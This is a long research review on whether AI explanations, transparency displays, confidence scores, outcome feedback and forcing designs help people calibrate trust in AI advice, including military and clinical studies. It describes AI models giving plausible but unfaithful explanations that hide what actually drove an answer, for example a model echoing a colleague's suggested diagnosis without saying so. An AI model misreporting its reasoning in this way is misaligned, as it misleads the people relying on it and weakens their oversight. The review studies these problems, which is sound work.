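An explanation is especially dangerous when it reads well, supports a wrong answer and omits the real reason for it. For example, a doctor might type in a patient's symptoms and add that a colleague suspects pneumonia. The model adopts the colleague's guess and writes three sensible paragraphs about the cough, the fever and the X-ray. The doctor takes this as a second opinion, although it only repeats the colleague's. Every sentence in the explanation may be true, so checking each one would not reveal that the model would have given a different diagnosis if the doctor had not mentioned the colleague.

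There is some direct evidence that people cannot spot unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response rated it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, provide indirect evidence. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Each judgement came with a chain of thought, and the researchers had put an error into most of these. When asked, people reported a factual or logical error in 69.0% of the chains of thought that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that skipped a necessary step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains of thought that had none, so some of the 39.4%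 were probably false alarms. When people missed an error, they trusted the system about as much as when there was none.

People were less likely to report an error when a text was worded confidently. They reported one in 40.5% of texts with phrases such as "it is evident that", compared with 47.0% of texts with neutral wording. Their trust in the system did not change, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the effect.

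The missing steps in that experiment left a gap in the argument that a careful reader could notice. When a model hides the cause of its answer, it can give a complete argument instead, which leaves no such gap. Even if people were asked to look for an error in the doctor's three paragraphs, which they usually aren't, they would therefore probably do worse than 39.4%.

Palod and colleagues' results suggest that a convincing trace can strongly affect whether people accept a wrong answer. Their published percentages imply that people accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and about 22% when they rated it as unhelpful. People gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. But if the trace itself influenced their judgment, traces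 that are easier to follow could lead people to accept more wrong answers, unless those traces also make mistakes easier to see.

The doctor can repeat the researchers' test by asking the model again in a new conversation and leaving out the colleague's guess. This takes less than a minute and doesn't depend on reading the explanation well. If the diagnosis changes, the guess probably affected it, even if the explanation didn't mention the guess. The test works only for influences that the doctor suspects and can remove.

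## Does transparency help trained operators and professionals?

Most experiments on explanations have used untrained volunteers. Operators and professionals know the job better, and many watch a live display of what a system is doing instead of reading an explanation of a finished answer. In simulations of unmanned-vehicle control, displays that showed a system's reasons usually helped people accept good advice and sometimes helped them reject bad advice. But few of the people tested were professionals, and in a trial with practising clinicians, explanations did not clearly protect them against a biased model.

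### Three levels of information

The usual framework for live displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) for people who supervise an agent, meaning a robot or program that plans or acts partly on its own. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. In Mica Endsley's theory, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Under the framework, a display should support the same three levels of knowledge about the agent.

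| Level | What the display tells the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and proposed action | Send this aircraft to search the sector |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | It is the fastest aircraft available |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | It should arrive first, but fog may slow it |

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, not the reasoning.

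They do not expect more transparency to raise trust, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also list an outcome that most measures of reliance miss, in which the operator rightly overrides the agent but makes the wrong correction. For example, an operator might reject a drone's route through a storm and send it within range of enemy radar instead. A measure that counts only whether the operator rejected bad advice would score this as a success.

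### Commanding unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the three levels on people playing an operator in charge of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the participant chose between them. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed what the agent was uncertain about.

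According to the National Academies committee, adding the reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty raised them by a further 2% and 14%. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the rate of correct use as 87% with reasoning and 89% with both reasoning and uncertainty, which is not a reliable difference. The committee's gains are therefore in percentage points, and the rate of correct use with only the basic plan must have been about 76%.

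The value of each addition depends on how often the agent is wrong. The last two columns below weight the gains by the shares of right and wrong advice, assuming the gains would stay the same with a more reliable agent.

| Information added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Gain in correct decisions, agent wrong 3 times in 8 | Gain if it were wrong 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
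| Reasoning | +11 points | +12 points | +11.4 points | +11.1 points |
| Uncertainty | +2 points | +14 points | +6.5 points | +2.6 points |

These results are better than those of most experiments on explanations, because people did better both when the agent's advice was right and when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the agent's mistakes came from lacking information that the participants had. Someone who has read that the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden can look through the agent's reasons, find only speed and sensor coverage, and notice that concealment is missing. Noticing an omission like this is easier than finding a flaw in the reasoning itself.

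Transparency doesn't always help, however. In the hiring experiment described earlier, participants also knew something important that the AI did not, but seeing its reasoning made them overrule it less often. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment chose between only two plans, and rejecting the wrong one gave them the right one, so the experiment could not show whether a display helps people find a good alternative for themselves.

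### When more information does not help

The National Academies committee also cites a 2022 review of 15 studies of transparent automation, in which Wickens and colleagues found significant support for transparency as a remedy for "out-of-the-loop" problems. These problems arise when a person supervising automation loses track of what is happening. The committee adds that the kinds of information displayed varied widely across the studies, so it is unclear which are worth showing in real time.

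Bhaskara's review of five earlier studies is more cautious. Displaying the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but Bhaskara counts two studies in which further information worsened some aspect of it. In one of them, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested changes of route. The basic message only recommended a change. A second version added the reason, dense fog in the area, and a third also gave the age of the fog report. Giving the reason improved route decisions only marginally. Adding the report's age seemed to create ambiguity, since an operator who sees that the report is an hour old has to work out whether the fog is still there.

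The results for trust were inconsistent too. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In a study of a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, showing the robot's reasoning raised trust, but showing its uncertainty did not. Participants also understood the situation better when they saw the robot's reasoning and predictions, but this improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

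Most studies have found that fuller displays don't increase workload, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to because operators have more to read. Bhaskara found no increase in the five studies, and Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. But the National Academies committee cites a 2019 study in which information about uncertainty increased workload, and others in which too much information harmed people with certain personalities.

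A fuller display can even reduce workload if it does some of the operator's work. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. On each mission, they chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, using a stated weight for each criterion. Environmental factors such as rain changed these values only if they lay on a vehicle's path. The fuller display showed which factors the system had taken into account and how they affected each vehicle. With it, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. This fits the theory that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, because participants could compare the listed factors with the map.

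The same paper describes less favourable results from similar tasks:

- In two earlier studies, fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the advice in general. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mainly because they accepted more of the right advice.
- In a third, they rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling the two apart.
- In a fourth, researchers told participants how reliable the system was before each set of missions. A fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but did not stop them accepting it when reliability was high. They may not have read the display closely when they expected the advice to be good.

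The fourth result matters most for real operations, because armed forces and shipping companies would presumably deploy only systems they expect to be right nearly all the time.

Few of these studies recruited professionals, but an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis that includes this work, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. Because the navigators' task was to interpret what the system displayed, the experiment provides useful evidence about understanding but does not directly measure whether they would overrule the system when it was wrong.

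### Reasons that designers already know

The agents in the unmanned-vehicle experiments weighed a few named factors, such as speed, fuel and sensor coverage. Their designers knew these factors and could show them on the screen without having to extract reasons from the internal calculations of a large network.

For such a network, level 1 is fairly easy, because a developer can show the action the network proposes without knowing how it arrived at it. Past results can supply much of level 3, including how often similar plans have succeeded. Level 2 is difficult because the developer would need a post-hoc explanation, a reading of the network's activity, or the model's own chain of thought, and none of these is guaranteed to be faithful.

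A language model could easily write, in the same format as the displays in these experiments, that an aircraft is the fastest available and has the right camera for fog. The sentence would look the same whether or not speed and cameras had affected the recommendation. These experiments are therefore evidence about how accurate reasons can help an operator, but they provide almost no evidence about the effects of plausible reasons that may be false.

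### DARPA's programme

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, worked with learned models. It aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. The Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked on their own, for instance through an online marketplace, so most participants were the kind that earlier experiments had used.

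According to the retrospective, users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but an explanation improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need it. An explanation that took too much effort to interpret could make performance worse. Designers therefore have to match the explanation to the difficulty of the task, as Vasconcelos and colleagues later found with mazes of different sizes.

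Gunning and colleagues also report that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for edge cases, the unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on beer reviews and law questions, where explaining a wrong answer made people more likely to accept it. Gunning and colleagues draw on individual teams' experiments with their own systems, not a single test across all of them, so their finding shows that explanations can help people catch errors but not that they usually do. Some of them also managed the programme, which is a reason to give more weight to the separate experiments than to the retrospective's overall verdict.

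### Reviewing an agent after the event

One of DARPA's teams, at Oregon State University, found that people needed both explanations and help in using them. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the several experiments that led to this conclusion.

In the first, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried to predict its next move at 14 points. Some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each move, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's workings significantly better than those who saw neither. Predictions varied greatly from one situation to another in every group, and the study found no evidence that any group improved with practice.

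The team then built an agent that chose its moves by searching a tree of possible futures, and displayed part of that tree. This explanation is faithful in that the agent does use the tree to decide, but it does not explain why the agent's learned components scored one future higher than another. In a comparison of 22 students, those who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, while those who saw an agent with no model of the future made 20.

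Dodge and colleagues noticed that participants also had to work out for themselves how to assess an agent. They adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s, in which soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. In their version, a person predicts what the agent should do over the next few rounds, watches what it does, studies the explanation, and writes down why it acted as it did and what it should change. Predicting first discourages people from accepting the agent's actions uncritically.

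In the final experiment, people with experience of strategy games but no training in AI looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did had higher precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) and higher recall (the share of real flaws that were reported). For example, if an agent has ten flaws and someone reports eight, of which five are real, precision is five out of eight, or 62.5%, and recall is five out of ten, or 50%.

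Both groups had explanations, so the gain came from the procedure. This is encouraging for specialists who think overloaded military operators must learn about a system before or after a mission instead of during it. But finding flaws in a recorded game is different from noticing them while supervising an aircraft, and the experiment did not test whether people who had reviewed an agent would rely on it more selectively afterwards.

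### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect professionals from a systematically biased model. They showed 457 hospital clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. In some cases they saw predictions from a normal model, and in some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an image explanation highlighting the regions of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

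| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points of accuracy (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), although clinicians could in principle have seen from them that the model was relying on parts of the image unrelated to the disease. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a useful benefit or a small additional harm. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would be less accurate with the biased model than with no AI.

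This study provides some of the best evidence on professionals because its participants had the medical knowledge that online volunteers lack. That knowledge did not make a highlighted X-ray easy to check. The highlighting shows where the model's evidence came from but not how the model used it, and a clinician still has to recognise when the emphasis is wrong. The study used written cases online, so it doesn't show how clinicians would behave with a patient present or after months of using the same system.

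### Experience with AI and automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. The task involved a military kind of decision, but the sample represented the general public rather than trained security personnel. The experiment also did not compare different explanations of the advice.

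Its most interesting finding is that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate their competence. The researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. If knowledge of AI does cause the pattern, a short introductory course could turn underreliance into overreliance.

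### Language models in military targeting

Armed forces already use language models in operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Pentagon data put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

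A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people may have worked in parallel. If ten teams had shared the targets equally and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The number of reviewers, the evidence they saw and how often they rejected a target would be far more useful for judging how much they relied on the system than the number of targets is.

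In a commentary that reports no experiment, Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too much. They also worry that operators may learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That is a reason to test the models, but it doesn't establish the error rate of a targeting system that draws on military data.

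The pace of deployment makes calibration harder, because an operator who has learned where one model fails may have to start again with the next. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. In May the department raised the number of companies authorised to supply them on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

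Having a person approve each decision is not enough to solve this. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure human control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The record of an approval would look the same whether the person checked carefully or only glanced at the coordinates.

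Much military use of language models does not involve targeting. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for generative AI, has reached 1.5 million users. This figure is evidence that people have access to the tools and try them, but it does not show whether they notice wrong answers.

### How the US Air Force is trying to build trust

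The Air Force faces the problem most directly with its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside piloted fighters. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to operators' trust in the aircraft. Simulations at least let the organisers know when the aircraft made a mistake, so they could measure whether operators caught it.

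In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with autonomous wingmen writes that pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour by a machine as a malfunction, but an autonomous wingman may do something unexpected because it has found a better option. If it suddenly turns away, it may be about to distract an enemy or to collide with a friendly aircraft. The pilot wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for use across different aircraft. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent instead of for a person, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Air Combat Command has already drafted three volumes of flying publications for these aircraft.

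This would amount to calibrating trust by type of task, which requires good estimates of how often the agent fails at each one. It would also make the agent's reasons more valuable, because if surprise no longer signals an error, the operator needs another way to tell a good surprise from a bad one. The obvious thing to display is the aircraft's current goal.

The Air Force has formed an AI Action Team of about 100 people, which is preparing training to give everyone basic AI literacy, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn's results are a reason to check that this training makes people more selective about when they use AI, and not just more willing to use it. Air Force Materiel Command has published a strategy that calls for measures of trustworthiness, a registry of AI uses and a way to record lessons learned,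 as ExecutiveGov reports in *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Making operators comfortable is a reasonable aim if they are too wary of a good system, but not if they already rely on it too much.

The Air Force has also tested AI that helps plan battles. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* reports that in 2025 two systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could compare. This count measures the systems' speed, but to learn about reliance, the Air Force would need to know how many solutions were bad and whether commanders chose any of the bad ones.

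### What field records would have to contain

To measure calibration in operations, a command would have to record the operator's judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, the recommendation itself, the operator's decision, and what turned out to be true. To learn whether transparency helped, it would also have to record what the display showed and compare operators who saw different displays. No armed force appears to have published such records for a language model.

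The correctness of the system's advice is often the hardest thing to establish. If an analyst rejects a proposed target, nobody strikes it, and nobody may ever find out whether the system was right. Even a complete log would contain more evidence of bad advice that people followed than of good advice they rejected. If a command judged its operators by that log alone, they could reduce their recorded errors by rejecting more targets, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

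## What else can calibrate trust besides explanations?

People can judge when to trust a model without understanding how it works if they have other evidence about when it is likely to be right. Developers can display the model's confidence in each answer, tell people afterwards whether the answer was right, or describe the kinds of cases the model handles well and badly. They can also design the interface to make people think before accepting the model's advice. In experiments, all four measures changed how people relied on AI, but their effects on accuracy were small, often too small to detect.

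### Showing the model's confidence

Many models calculate a probability for each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80 of 100 answers marked 80% are right. Trust calibration, by contrast, is a property of the person using the model. Calibrated probabilities help people judge individual answers only if they vary from answer to answer. A model that is right 75% of the time and marks every answer 75% is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its probabilities which answers are wrong.

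In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to use eight census details, such as age and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Only half of them saw the model's prediction before choosing. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the model was unsure about many of them.

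People who did not see the model's confidence chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who did see it chose the prediction significantly more often when confidence was above 80%, even when the prediction was hidden. But their final answers were no more accurate. The model was right in 75% of these cases and the people in 65%, and people did worse than the model in every confidence band. If a model's confidence is 55%, overruling it improves accuracy only if the person would be right more than 55% of the time on such cases. When the model's confidence was very high, people mostly agreed with it already.

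In a second experiment, people saw a bar chart of how far each census detail pushed the prediction up or down. Like people given no extra information, they adopted the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. The chart showed confidence indirectly, since bars that nearly cancel out indicate an unsure model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people only checked whether the largest bar made sense. That bar was often marital status, which is a sensible reason whether or not the model is sure. With nine people per group, this is weak evidence that explanations cannot calibrate trust, although the effect of showing confidence was large enough to show up in groups that small.

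People also take their own confidence into account. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Participants reached only 49.8% accuracy with the AI's answers, and 48.8% after explanations, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the result suggests that confidence displays have limits, since people who are already sure may not change their answer when they see that the AI is 80% confident.

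### Uncertainty within a language model's answer

A language model's answer can contain several claims, and a single uncertainty score may not show which one is weak. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays of uncertainty on 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. The model's answer was right for four questions and wrong for four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups each saw one of three displays: a score for the whole answer, scores for each step in a diagram of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

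Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. The shading raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers (a table in the paper implies a larger rise for the wrong ones), so people accepted more of the model's answers without becoming more selective.

The step scores had a different drawback, which was that people who saw them checked the model's answers less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They did not agree with the model more often. They seem to have treated the diagram as a check in itself, although it came from the same model as the answer.

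The experiment does not isolate the effect of finer detail, because the scores also came from different sources. The model wrote its own estimates for the whole answer and the steps, while the researchers scored each word by its probability, which is not the probability that the claim is true. If "large" and "big" fit a sentence equally well, each may get a low probability even when the fact is certain. Villavicencio and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores may have been overconfident, which could explain why none of the displays improved accuracy.

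### Describing where the model is strong and weak

People can go by a model's record on similar cases instead of its own confidence. In *Beyond Predictions*, a study with US Army funding, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used a random forest to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000. They then trained a single decision tree to predict where the forest would be wrong. The tree sorts cases into groups, and the forest's accuracy can differ between them. The tree had 517 nodes, too many to show to participants, so they saw only the forest's accuracy for "similar individuals", such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

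The 272 participants each judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a note that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored 2.5 and 3.5 points higher than people who saw only the prediction, which is the fairer comparison, but Behzad and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. Both groups scored slightly above the model's 80%.

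The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers had chosen these eight so that the confidence score and the accuracy figure were both suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with showing only the prediction, showing a misleading confidence score nearly tripled the odds that people followed the wrong advice, and showing a misleading accuracy figure nearly doubled them. Suitably low figures reduced the odds by about 40% for confidence and 45% for accuracy. Behzad and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score, but the differences between the two were not significant.

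Accuracy figures for small groups also take a lot of work to establish, because someone has to find the right answer for many cases of each kind. If the 82.5% came from only 40 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 94%. A model's strengths can also shift. Behzad and colleagues trained and tested their models on data from 2018. If a recession changed which jobs pay well, the display would still show 82.5% until someone collected new results.

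A description of a model's errors in words might stay useful longer than a number. Someone who is told that a model is often wrong about self-employed people under 30 could apply the warning to a new case without recalculating anything, and might notice when it no longer held. The experiment did not test such descriptions.

### Telling people whether the advice was right

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing the forecast of a model that was about 79% accurate. Some also saw how much each detail affected the model's forecasts, either in general or for that couple. About half learned the couple's actual decision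 before the next case.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight people gave to advice, which is how far they moved from their first estimate divided by the gap between that estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the model's forecast of 80% and ends at 70% has moved 30 points out of 40, a weight of 0.75.

Feedback increased this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of explanations was at most about half as large and mostly not significant. Feedback improved accuracy much less, reducing people's errors by 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the other. Explanations had no significant effect on errors in either experiment.

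One reason for the small gain is that feedback made people more erratic. With feedback, they went beyond the model's forecast in 21% of estimates, compared with 8% without it, and moved away from the forecast in 7%, compared with 3%. If following the model had made their last estimate worse, they gave it less weight on the next case. This is an overreaction when outcomes are uncertain. If a perfectly calibrated model gives couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, three in ten still won't want one, and someone who discounts the model after each of these cases will make less use of good advice.

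The experiments cannot show whether feedback improved trust calibration, because the weight of advice measures how far people shift toward the advice, not whether they shift when they should. Participants also had ideal conditions, since they learned every outcome immediately, which few doctors do. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its feedback covers only the applicants it accepted.

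### Making people think first

Accurate information about a model doesn't help someone who accepts its advice without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is a feature of an interface or procedure, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

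The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary ones that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Design | Copied the AI when it was wrong | Chose correctly when it was wrong | Chose correctly in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

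The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. They seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. For the complete decision, including the replacement ingredient, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, not a significant difference.

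People handled wrong advice better in the conditions they trusted and liked less. On average, though, the forcing designs scored only slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and for whether people would like to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), and neither difference was significant. Among people who enjoy thinking hard, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%, but they trusted and liked these designs significantly less. If an organisation let its staff choose whether to use them, some of the people who benefit most would probably opt out.

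A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 decisions, and a pilot about to hit another aircraft cannot wait at all. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to deliberate only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. To pick those cases, the system would need a well-calibrated estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Which failures interpretability could repair

Developers can correct average overconfidence without looking inside the model. If answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, developers can display 75% instead, as long as future cases resemble the ones they checked. Interpretability could help in individual cases, for example by revealing that a confident diagnosis rests on a pen mark. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations to a confidence display, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding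 confidence to an explanation. But neither experiment tested whether explanations protect people from scores that are systematically too high. Behzad and colleagues showed people misleading scores, but didn't give them the model's reasons.

In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, explanations did not substitute for feedback. People who saw explanations but no outcomes could judge the model's reasons, but they were no more accurate than people who saw neither. Explanations did not make feedback more useful either, which counts against the suggestion from Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments that the two work well together. Ahn and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they assigned both at random, although ten scored cases give people little time to learn which reasons accompany mistakes. They did not test delayed feedback.

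Reading an explanation takes time, which a hurried operator lacks. Interpretability could still help if the explanation makes the answer quicker to check, or if the operator has learned the model's weaknesses beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues set no time limit in their experiment. Everyone who used a forcing design could also see explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations contributed anything.

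The strongest argument for adding interpretability is that conditions can change and make an accuracy figure out of date, as the factory closure does in Véliz and colleagues' example. Someone who can see the model's reasons may notice the problem before anyone has collected new results. Behzad and colleagues could test this by using cases from a later year, after some job had become much better paid, and telling half the participants which details the model had relied on.
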